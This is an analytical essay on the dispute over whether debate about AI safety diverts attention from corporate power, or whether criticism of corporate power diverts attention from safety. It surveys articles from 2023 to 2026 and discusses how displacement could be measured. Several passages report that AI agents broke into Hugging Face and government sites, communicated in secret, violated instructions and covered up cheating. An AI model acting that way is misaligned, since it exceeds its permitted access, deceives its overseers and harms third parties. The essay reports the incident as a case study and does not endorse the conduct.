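# Does framing AI as a question of corporate power displace attention from safety?

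## What is being claimed, and what would count as displacement?

People who think artificial intelligence needs more oversight disagree about which danger should come first. Some work on AI safety, which is research and policy meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Their gravest worry is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others focus mainly on the companies that build the systems and how little anyone can do to hold them to account. Since 2023, people on each side have accused the other of drawing attention away from the real problem.

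The distraction argument against the safety side holds that debate about AI safety, above all existential risk, diverts attention from corporate power and from present harms of AI, such as biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and job loss. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

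The reverse claim is that debate about corporate power diverts attention from AI safety. Fewer people state it outright, but Alexander (2026) comes close in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He replies to commentators who treat the companies' warnings as a ploy to hype the product, hide near-term harms or win favourable rules, and argues that none of these explanations is true. The reverse claim adds to his argument a prediction that people who have learned to treat warnings as sales pitches will discount them even from speakers with no commercial interest.

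A third group sees no need to choose between the two concerns. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on the problems AI causes now could also help prevent the extinction threats. Sharma and Monalisa start *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* from the competition between companies, which can keep even a cautious firm from slowing down. They ask both whether people will keep control of AI and whether decisions about its direction have already escaped democratic control. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, includes the danger of catastrophe in its case against private companies.

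### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

The current dispute began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned that humanity might lose control of its civilisation, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter also complained about corporate power, saying that decisions about whether to take that risk "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

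Critics answered within days. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a paper the letter cited, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". In a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), Mitchell's co-authors on that paper listed ongoing harms they thought the letter had overlooked, including the concentration of power in a few people's hands. They agreed with the letter's sentence about tech leaders but rejected its picture of "powerful digital minds", which they called imaginary.

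On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and by prominent academics, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people already experience also need addressing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that industry leaders who believed today's systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. In June, Nature joined the criticism with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the machines* that the journal had not considered the consequences of being wrong.

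By September 2024, people had come to stereotype the debate as one between two camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) challenged this stereotype in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They found many people whose views fit neither camp, and policy proposals that both camps supported. The Future of Life Institute has since taken positions associated with each camp. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and in March 2026 it published a declaration warning against "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

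In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's August technical report dated the attack to 11–13 July. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had also hacked American and Australian government websites. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him within a day. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger found this sequence suspicious.

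The distraction argument returned along with the safety warnings. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, had already described a deliberate strategy of distraction in August. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless". But not all the critics of 2026 repeat the position of 2023. Kinzinger, for example, says the danger is real but still fears that it will distract the public from powerful people. So someone can hold the distraction argument without thinking the safety warnings are false.

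### The terms

Corporate power is the ability of AI companies to shape markets, public policy and people's lives without effective accountability. For example, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's centre for testing AI models, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies were promising to write their own auditing rules and choose their own evaluators, and were not asking for more oversight from the centre.

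Writers often include corporate power among AI's present harms, as the DAIR Institute did in its list. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A small firm with no influence over laws can sell a biased tool for screening tenants, and a giant company that picks its own auditor exercises power before anyone is harmed. So if we found that talk of safety left interest in algorithmic bias unchanged, we would learn little about its effect on interest in corporate power.

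The word "safety" is also ambiguous. The pause letter's demand for shared safety protocols, to be audited by outside experts, uses it in the sense given above. Bristow and colleagues point out that if the word covers only extinction, it implies that a biased policing system is not a safety matter for the people it harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, uses it more broadly still. She told the Los Angeles Times that talk of existential risk was pushing aside "safety-critical risks that exist today", and gave military AI as her example. Two people who tell a pollster that they care about AI safety can therefore mean quite different things.

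The other terms come from the study of politics and the media.

- An agenda is the set of issues that a public, the news media or a government attends to at a given time, ranked by prominence. The extinction statement was a bid for a place on one, since its signatories asked for a rank beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- Salience is how prominent or important an issue is to a person or an institution. It differs from belief. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but a person can say so when asked and not think of it again for a month. For that person AI risk is believed and has low salience.
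- A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its causes, victims and remedies over others. The headline of Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) keeps the catastrophe from the safety debate and moves the blame to the companies.

### One event, two frames

The Hugging Face break-in can be framed as a question of corporate power or of safety. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) doubts that the agents acted of their own volition, but still recounts that they communicated in secret, violated their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating.

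A reporter can present this as a failure of control. In that account, the cause is the system, which pursued its task in ways its instructions prohibited. Everybody is a potential victim, because a more capable successor might do the same where nobody can stop it. The remedies are stronger containment, research on making such systems do what people intend, or slower development.

The same reporter can tell the story as a failure of corporate accountability. In that version, the cause is a company that let its agents out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the victim is another firm that never agreed to take part. The obvious remedies become legal liability, outside inspection and a regulator with the authority to stop a test. The Stochastic Parrots team had argued for this framing in a 2023 DAIR Institute statement, which said that accountability lies with the builders of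 a system and not with the artifact.

Both accounts can be true. An agent can be hard to control and its maker careless, and some remedies, such as independent testing, make sense under either account. One Los Angeles Times article included both. It described the incidents as companies failing to police themselves, and later reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, fears AI is advancing faster than companies can control. Anyone counting articles by account has to decide how to classify one that includes both.

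Corporate power can compete with safety in two ways. As a separate issue, it can take up news space or hearing time that would have gone to safety. As a frame, it leaves the event in the news but changes what readers think should be done about it. If journalists switched from the first account of the break-in to the second, coverage of dangerous agents would not fall, but attention to research on controlling them might.

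### Where displacement could occur

One issue displaces another when attention to the first causes the second to get less attention than it otherwise would have. This could happen in people's minds, in news coverage, on government agendas, or in how money and expertise are allocated. Both sides tend to speak of "attention" without distinguishing between these.

Surveys and experiments measure individual concern. A researcher can show people a warning about extinction and then ask how much they worry about the power of AI companies. The researcher learns how worried those people are shortly after reading the warning, but not whether an editor dropped a story about data centres that week. The readers may also worry for reasons they didn't get from a newspaper, such as their own jobs.

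News coverage has a harder limit, since a front page has room for only so many stories. But complaints about coverage are sometimes more about who is heard than which topics are covered. Nature's editorial objected that company executives and technologists dominated the conversation while other communities were left out. Counting articles by subject would miss this, because the number of stories on corporate power could stay the same while executives supplied most of the quotations.

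Government agendas, meaning hearings, bills, agencies and enforcement, can diverge entirely from public concern. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* describes widespread panic over AI in 2026 that produced little legislation, because lawmakers feared handicapping American firms and losing ground to China. Kokotajlo, who now leads a safety advocacy organisation, told the Los Angeles Times of a related fear, that the companies' talk dissipates the political will that has built up. On his account, attention to AI safety can rise while action on it stalls, without corporate-power campaigners playing any part.

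Money and expertise are different again, because a foundation can spend each grant only once and a researcher has only so many hours in a week. Mulgan argues that university ethics centres and similar bodies absorb bright people who might otherwise work on enforceable rules. Bristow and colleagues report a broader claim, that existential risk draws funding and talent away from social harms, and note that some on the safety side dispute it. Even when budgets are fixed, the money and people that go to one AI cause need not come from another. A donor who takes up AI safety may previously have given to malaria prevention, and a new recruit may otherwise have gone into banking.

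These places influence one another, since legislators read newspapers and donors talk to legislators, but only loosely, so a result has to be established separately in each. If an experiment found that worrying about corporate power did not make people worry less about safety, a parliamentary committee with a crowded calendar could still have dropped one issue for the other. A trade-off in the committee would not show that the public had stopped caring.

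### What displacement requires

The definition requires a comparison with a situation that nobody observes. Let *A*₁ be the attention that corporate power receives during an intense debate about AI safety, and *A*₀ the attention it would have received at the same time without that debate. The distraction argument is true for that place and period if *A*₁ is smaller than *A*₀, and the amount displaced is *A*₀ − *A*₁. The reverse claim is defined the same way, with the two issues swapped.

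A simple before-and-after count can mislead in either direction. Suppose that newspapers ran 100 articles a month on the power of AI companies before a great safety scare and 150 after it. That looks like a gain. If anger over data centres would have pushed the figure to 200 anyway, the scare displaced 50 articles. Or suppose that the count fell from 100 to 80, but would have sunk to 60 as an antitrust case ended. In that case the scare added 20, even though coverage went down. (A smaller share of a larger total is not enough either; whether issues compete for a fixed total is a question of its own.)

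How well *A*₀ can be estimated depends on where attention is measured. In studies of individuals, an experimenter can show a safety message to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another, which serves as the counterfactual. Researchers cannot randomise front pages or legislatures, so they have to project an earlier trend or compare with an issue that the debate did not touch, and the estimate is only as good as the comparison. An event like the Hugging Face break-in makes this harder, because it can raise interest in both issues and hide a trade-off between them.

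Much of what the two sides offer as evidence does not bear on this difference. Mitchell's remark about active harms is a judgement about priorities, and she may be right even if the letter did not change how much attention those harms received. Price and Connelly's rebuke to Nature is likewise about what a leading journal ought to take seriously, and does not measure what its readers stopped thinking about.

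The motive for a warning is also a separate question from its effect on attention. Lennard finds it suspicious that the executives' warnings arrived just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. Even if the executives meant to change the subject, they may have failed, and the opposition may have kept growing. Alexander responds with evidence that they are sincere, such as Amodei's discussion of the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That is a good reply to the charge of bad faith, but a sincere warning can still crowd out other news.

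Two people could agree exactly on the size of the displacement, *A*₀ − *A*₁, and still disagree about whether it is bad. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to the probability that each side gives to AI escaping human control, and they recommend testing the disputed claims empirically where possible. Someone who puts that probability near zero will regard any attention this risk takes from corporate power as wasted, while someone who puts it at ten percent may think the trade a good one.

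## Why do critics say that safety talk diverts attention from corporate power?

Critics who call AI safety a distraction give at least four reasons. Some think that regulators and researchers can attend to only so much at once. Some think that stories about machines acting on their own obscure the role of the firms that built them. Others complain that the debate lets company executives define the danger, or that fear of catastrophe leads to rules that favor the biggest companies. A single article often combines several of these arguments, but they rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

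In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the argument from versions in the popular media, using two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that talk with these effects distracts people from the harms AI causes today. They examined whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone, and found the argument largely unsupported.

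Their version of the argument is about present harms in general, though, and it treats corporate power only as a cause of the distraction. An executive who dominates a policy discussion gains power even if no one forgets about biased software. A critic whose main worry is corporate power could therefore lose the argument about distraction and still have grounds to object to the executive's influence.

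### Attention is finite

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, gave a detailed account of how a warning could crowd out other work. They wrote the essay for the magazine Noema after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Legislatures, researchers and funders can deal with only some of the problems in front of them.
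2. People take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention gathers on a few topics.
3. Extinction is so severe in theory that, once somebody raises it, it draws more attention than its probability warrants.
4. That attention comes at the expense of problems such as surveillance, job losses and the concentration of wealth and power.

Richards and colleagues use Pascal's wager to explain why extinction draws so much concern. The wager holds that a person should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because damnation would be infinitely bad. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. If extinction is infinitely bad, its expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, and it outranks every other problem. Richards and colleagues reply that nobody sets priorities this way in practice. A large asteroid could also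 wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because it is improbable.

Critics argue that safety talk does harm beyond the time it takes up. They say regulators who are thinking about a future superintelligence will write rules for it, and those rules may fit today's problems badly. Similarly, a researcher who has to fill in a questionnaire about extinction may give less thought to whether a model amplifies social biases.

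Two weeks before the extinction statement, Oxford Internet Institute professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had already urged people to focus on today's problems. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match people across a wide range of tasks, is too poorly defined to guide research and draws people away from clearer goals they could reach sooner. In a poll of AI experts it cites, 77 percent preferred working on systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

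This version holds only if attention is zero-sum, so that a gain for one topic is a loss for another, and if much of the loss falls on corporate power. Richards and colleagues worry that extinction from AI will also draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. If most of the attention came from those topics, corporate power would lose very little. Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is always zero-sum and cite suggestive evidence that a focus on existential risk can raise interest in other AI risks. But they allow for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce that risk.

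Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritizing existential risk may hurt work on known harms, but that prioritizing known harms does not hurt work on existential risk. This is odd if attention is finite, because a committee that spends an hour on facial recognition has an hour less for runaway AI. They seem to reason that work on present problems also closes off routes to catastrophe. For example, teaching people to resist AI-powered scams might help them resist a manipulative superintelligence. But work on existential risk can also help with present problems. Swoboda and colleagues think that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

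The philosopher Huw Price disputes the premise that extinction gets more attention than it deserves. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) extends the reply to Nature that he wrote with Matthew Connelly the year before. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. One way to formalize this is to suppose that people will tolerate an expected loss of *L*. They can then ignore a danger of size *D* only if its probability is below *L*/*D*, which shrinks as *D* grows.

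Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight. He treats that as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everybody. He admits that such a rule might forbid almost anything if somebody imagines a big enough disaster, but says this doesn't matter for AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely. Price would answer that anyone who dismisses the danger needs to be very sure, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

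Even if Price is right to set a low bar for taking a danger seriously, that does not settle how much attention the danger should get. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on extinction should continue, and object only to making it a global priority. Price wants the same people to consider short-term and long-term risks together, partly because time and money are limited. That might waste less time and money, but it would not guarantee that any particular share goes to addressing corporate power.

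### Autonomous machines and the companies behind them

A company can also drop out of view while everyone is talking about its product. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, trace this to the word "AI" itself. The steps of their argument are:

1. "AI" covers so many things (models, applications, infrastructure, machines that nobody has built yet) that it does not pick out any one of them.
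2. People still hear it as the name of a single thing, and words such as "autonomous" and "agentic" encourage them to think that this thing acts by itself.
3. When something goes wrong, they blame the thing.
4. The people and companies who built and deployed the actual system escape scrutiny.

Luccioni and LaCroix apply this argument to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. They think that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of behaviour, when people could have examined them under familiar rules on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility. Their claim that "AI" has always been a marketing term draws on work by the linguist Emily Bender, who had also co-written the DAIR Institute's 2023 statement, and the sociologist Alex Hanna.

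They describe the result as an upside-down moral panic. In the classic cases sociologists study, authorities stir up fear of a marginal group. Here, company heads and investors spread fear of their own products, which advertises how powerful the products are. Luccioni and LaCroix think that opponents of AI unintentionally make this worse. For example, a protester carrying a placard of a killer robot helps spread the idea that the companies are selling something enormously powerful.

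This argument requires a trade-off in blame, in which readers who see the machine as the cause are less inclined to see the company as one. It doesn't require a fixed supply of attention, since coverage of the break-in could double and still leave out OpenAI's responsibility. Luccioni and LaCroix support the trade-off with headlines and examples but do not test it on readers, and it isn't obviously true. People hold the owner of a dangerous dog responsible precisely because the dog acts on its own, and the Los Angeles Times treated the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents as evidence that companies were failing to police themselves.

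That reply has less force against another part of Luccioni and LaCroix's argument, that people regularly turn social conflicts into technical puzzles. Suppose everyone agrees that OpenAI was at fault, and that the fault was poor alignment (the agents did not do what their makers intended). The remedy is then better engineering by OpenAI, and nobody asks who owns the data, who pays for the electricity or who collects the profits.

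### Who gets to define the problem

If AI is mainly an engineering problem, engineers and their employers are the natural people to ask about it. Nature complained in 2023 that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominated the conversation. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, explains how this could happen. If AGI is about to transform medicine, schools and work, then people who understand AI start to look like experts on all three. Most of them work for technology companies or depend on them. Nurses then have less say over AI in patient care, and parents have less say over facial recognition in classrooms. The insiders define the problem, and they are unlikely to include their own employers' power in it.

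Control over definitions extends to how researchers measure progress. The chapter cites a 2025 paper in which Laura Weidinger, Deborah Raji and others complained that AI evaluators care more about broad claims of general intelligence than about how systems perform in real use. If researchers judge systems by tests of general intelligence, the scores do not reflect failures in a hospital or a benefits office.

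In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) want to start by asking whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, which is linked to Microsoft's monopoly and the technology industry's business model, is good for society. They say the focus on hypothetical worlds has been misplaced, as have debates over whether a single system or application is good or bad. So they do not see safety talk as the only distraction from corporate power.

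Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent in the debate but doubt that talk of existential risk made them prominent. The tobacco and energy industries dominated discussion of their own products for decades, usually by playing down the dangers. On this view, AI companies' influence comes from their money and existing power, and they would have it without any talk of existential risk. Academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement, without the same financial interest. These points weaken the claim that safety talk caused the executives' dominance, but it could still have added to it. A politician might listen to a company head because of the company's money, and listen more closely because the subject is extinction.

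The argument about who speaks assumes only a weak form of zero-sum competition. A hearing can cover both corporate power and safety, but it has a limited number of witnesses, so a chief executive who testifies takes a place that someone else could have had.

Two open letters from the summer of 2026 illustrate how insiders define the problem. On 24 July, 25 technology companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, released Open Weights and American AI Leadership. They called for wider use of models with open weights, whose numerical parameters others can download to run or modify the model, and asked policymakers to avoid restrictions that might slow development. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier with support from two policy non-profits, and it received more than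 1,300 signatures. The employees warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which would make development too fast for society to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to slow it down.

Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) treats these apparently opposite letters as parts of one future. Under the first, AI spreads through the economy and public life. Under the second, governments manage the most advanced systems, and the few companies that build them become indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Neither changes who owns AI. Without alleging a secret agreement, the article points to assumptions all the signatories share and questions they leave out, such as who will own AI and whether the public has any right to refuse it.

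Pacing the Frontier partly fits the complaint about insiders, since its organisers work in the industry. But they were asking a government to slow their employers down, which is very different from executives asking to regulate themselves. Open Weights is a bigger problem for the distraction argument. Its signatories left out corporate ownership while arguing for fewer restrictions, so talk of safety can hardly be the reason they omitted it. Truthout itself also argues against open weights on safety grounds, because nobody can recall or patch every copy of a released model, and skilled people can remove its safeguards.

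### Rules that protect incumbents

Some critics think that large AI companies want safety rules because the rules would protect them from competition. Fear of catastrophe creates demand for special measures, such as licences for developers or strict requirements above a certain level of computing power. A large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one or a group that gives its models away, so competitors drop out and the incumbents keep the market. Luccioni and LaCroix make this argument but add that the effect depends on how the measures are designed. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on open release, which they think could make monopolies harder to prevent.

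This could happen without any loss of attention to corporate power. Newspapers could report on a monopoly every day while it grew. To make this an argument about distraction, its defenders must also claim that the public sees strict-looking rules pass, assumes somebody has dealt with the companies, and stops asking for more. None of the critics discussed here offers evidence for that last step.

The critics also disagree about whether fear leads to more regulation or less. Nature's editorial argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race one another, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The argument about licences instead holds that fear leads to more rules. Both could be true if governments subsidise their largest companies as national champions and put the burden of compliance on everyone else. But critics who believe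 this should say so, because otherwise any outcome will seem to confirm their argument.

Joe Biden's executive order on AI had reporting requirements that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Luccioni and LaCroix criticise it because it went out of date almost at once. But a threshold that high exempts small developers, so the requirements fall on the incumbents. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed. He was worried about burdening the state's AI companies, and he also signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes. If the companies' interests influenced the veto, they helped defeat a safety rule.

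Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion for funding of generative AI, nearly eight times the 2022 level. They think ChatGPT explains the rise better than fear of extinction does. In their account, its release attracted investors, and rapid development then made more people worried. The timing seems to support this, though the worry could then have led to more investment.

Since 2025 some critics have shifted their criticism from talk of extinction to talk of AGI. AI Now's chapter mainly argues that the constant promise of imminent AGI keeps money flowing into ever larger models. It cites Whittaker's point that the industry's faith in scale entrenched the few companies that already controlled the data and computing power. It adds that talk of existential risk often has the same effect, because it makes flawed systems sound all-powerful and feeds the idea of an arms race with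 China. Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, makes a related case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". An earlier version, *The Myth of AGI*, traces fears about AGI to three connected fallacies.

If belief in AGI, rather than warnings about it, is what helps the companies, people who warn about AGI are responsible for only part of that help, and perhaps a small part. A chief executive can raise money by promising to cure every disease, without mentioning human extinction. AI Now's chapter goes much further and argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It offers no way to separate their influence from that of people promoting AGI's benefits.

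### When the distraction is a data centre

Lennard suspected that executives were issuing their warnings to draw attention away from opposition to data centres, one of the most popular forms of resistance to the AI industry in the United States. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, first published in The Guardian, Schneier and Sanders worry that this opposition is itself a distraction. They think local objections to energy prices and land use are legitimate, but that a campaign centred on data centres obscures the companies' wider political and financial influence.

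Schneier and Sanders argue that the companies can withstand losing many of these fights. Protesters mostly defeat speculative, early-stage proposals. When officials in Saline township, Michigan, voted against a project backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build. The companies' larger aim is to capture the value that whole industries now produce, and they would rather argue about construction than about how schools and hospitals should use their products. Schneier and Sanders want campaigners to move on to state regulation, taxes on AI computation, publicly controlled AI and limits on corporate money in politics.

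They see a further distraction in the money that groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent on opposite sides of a Democratic congressional primary in New York. The two groups disagreed about "AI safety", and Schneier and Sanders argue that both companies gain whichever side wins, since the argument itself makes their products sound immensely powerful. That may be so, but it is difficult to see what the companies could do that would count against it. Support for a safety law and opposition to one are both marketing on this account. (What their lobbying has achieved is a separate question.)

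The essay challenges the idea that attention to present harms and attention to corporate power rise and fall together. Data centres that drive up electricity bills are a present harm, and Schneier and Sanders fear that attention to them comes at the expense of attention to corporate power. They may be wrong. As they concede, people may oppose data centres because it seems the only way to object to the companies. In that case the protests reflect concern about corporate power and could increase that concern. Either way, safety is only one of several subjects that might compete with corporate power for attention, and it may not be the main one.

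### Does it matter who is speaking?

Critics often support the distraction argument by pointing out what the companies stand to gain. Nature's editorial compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Price replies with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned of a catastrophe months earlier, and on the eve of the launch he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials were appalled by this advice, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Price concludes that people with interests at stake have reasons to attack whoever brings bad news, and that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

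The comparison with NASA is loose. There, the people who wanted to launch dismissed the warning, whereas some of the people warning about AI also decide whether to release it, which makes their interests harder to read. Price's argument is stronger for academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who have no AI company to promote. A speaker's interest in a claim does not make it false, but it gives listeners a reason to trust the speaker's word less and examine the evidence more, which they should do anyway for a danger as large as extinction.

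Two of the four arguments don't depend on anyone's motives. Richards and colleagues believe that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere and have simply not considered the side effects, but attention is limited, and sincere warnings would use it up as fast as insincere ones. Someone who sincerely fears autonomous machines might also lead people to overlook the company that made them. Interests matter more in deciding who should define the problem, since a person with a stake in the answer is a poor choice to settle it alone. They also give legislators a good reason to read closely any rule that an AI company supports, though whether the rule protects the company depends on what is in it.

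The people who argue about distraction have interests too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Risto Uuk, who helped to critique the distraction argument, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Swoboda and colleagues count Nick Clegg among the critics of existential-risk talk. He was Meta's president of global affairs when he said that current problems deserve full attention and called many of the predictions about AI speculative. People who want to curb Meta's power can end up repeating an argument that is useful to companies hoping to avoid strict rules on their most powerful models.

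## How could talk of corporate power push safety aside?

Criticism of AI companies could push safety aside in two ways. People who conclude that a safety warning serves a company's interests may also conclude that the danger is small. Or lawmakers who want to act on AI may choose remedies against market power, such as antitrust suits, and do nothing about dangerous systems. Either can happen without the other. For example, a senator might believe a safety warning and still spend the year on a bill to break up a cloud company.

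### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In resignation posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," which suggests he expected people to doubt his motives.

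Jacob Coxon had little to gain from warning that AI could kill us all. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, though he said current models pose no such threat.

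Dario Amodei had far more at stake when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all backed him, but according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right," and neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

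Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 housing crash, called the appeals self-serving. Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;*, a Greek report that draws on Business Insider, lists his four reasons:

1. Chatbots will not turn into AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
2. Competitors are catching up, and a slowdown favours the companies already in front.
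3. Companies that plan to sell shares need hype, and "we are so powerful we could be dangerous" provides it.
4. If progress or a share sale is slipping anyway, a company can present the delay as its own choice.

Burry went on to say that humanity has nothing to fear, at least for now. He seems to be discounting a danger because of who is warning about it, though his first reason is a technical claim about the danger itself, which would matter just as much if Amodei had nothing to gain. The other three reasons explain why a company might exaggerate, but by themselves they don't show that it did.

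Other sceptics did not go as far as Burry. Kinzinger, a former congressman who takes the danger seriously, thought that embedded evaluators might be a good idea but could also be a barrier to start-ups. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI until March 2026, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. In a post on 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, saying that their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He did not claim to know whether their unreleased models were dangerous, but said that if they refused to slow down without new rules, he would take that as proof of "another bid for regulatory capture".

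President Trump went further and called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Some of the distrust spread from executives to people who do not work for them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and is a natural candidate to supply evaluators. Sacks said it was not independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. By December, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) described the whole AI safety industry as controlled by Amodei and his associates. Readers who accept that have a reason to distrust almost anyone qualified to confirm a warning.

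### When is it reasonable to discount a warning?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much a warning should move a listener:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert with nothing to gain might raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing this expert's warning multiplies the listener's odds by eight, which raises the probability to about 47 percent. An executive who profits from alarm might give the same warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. That warning raises the probability from 10 percent to only about 13 percent. If the executive would warn equally often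 either way, the probability stays at 10 percent.

So distrust of the warning normally leaves the listener at their original estimate of 10 percent. To go lower, they need a further reason. They may have based the 10 percent on believing executives in the first place, or companies may warn more often when their products disappoint, as Burry's fourth reason implies. In the second case, the ratio would be below one, and the warning would count as evidence against the danger. Burry may be right, but he would have to show that companies behave this way.

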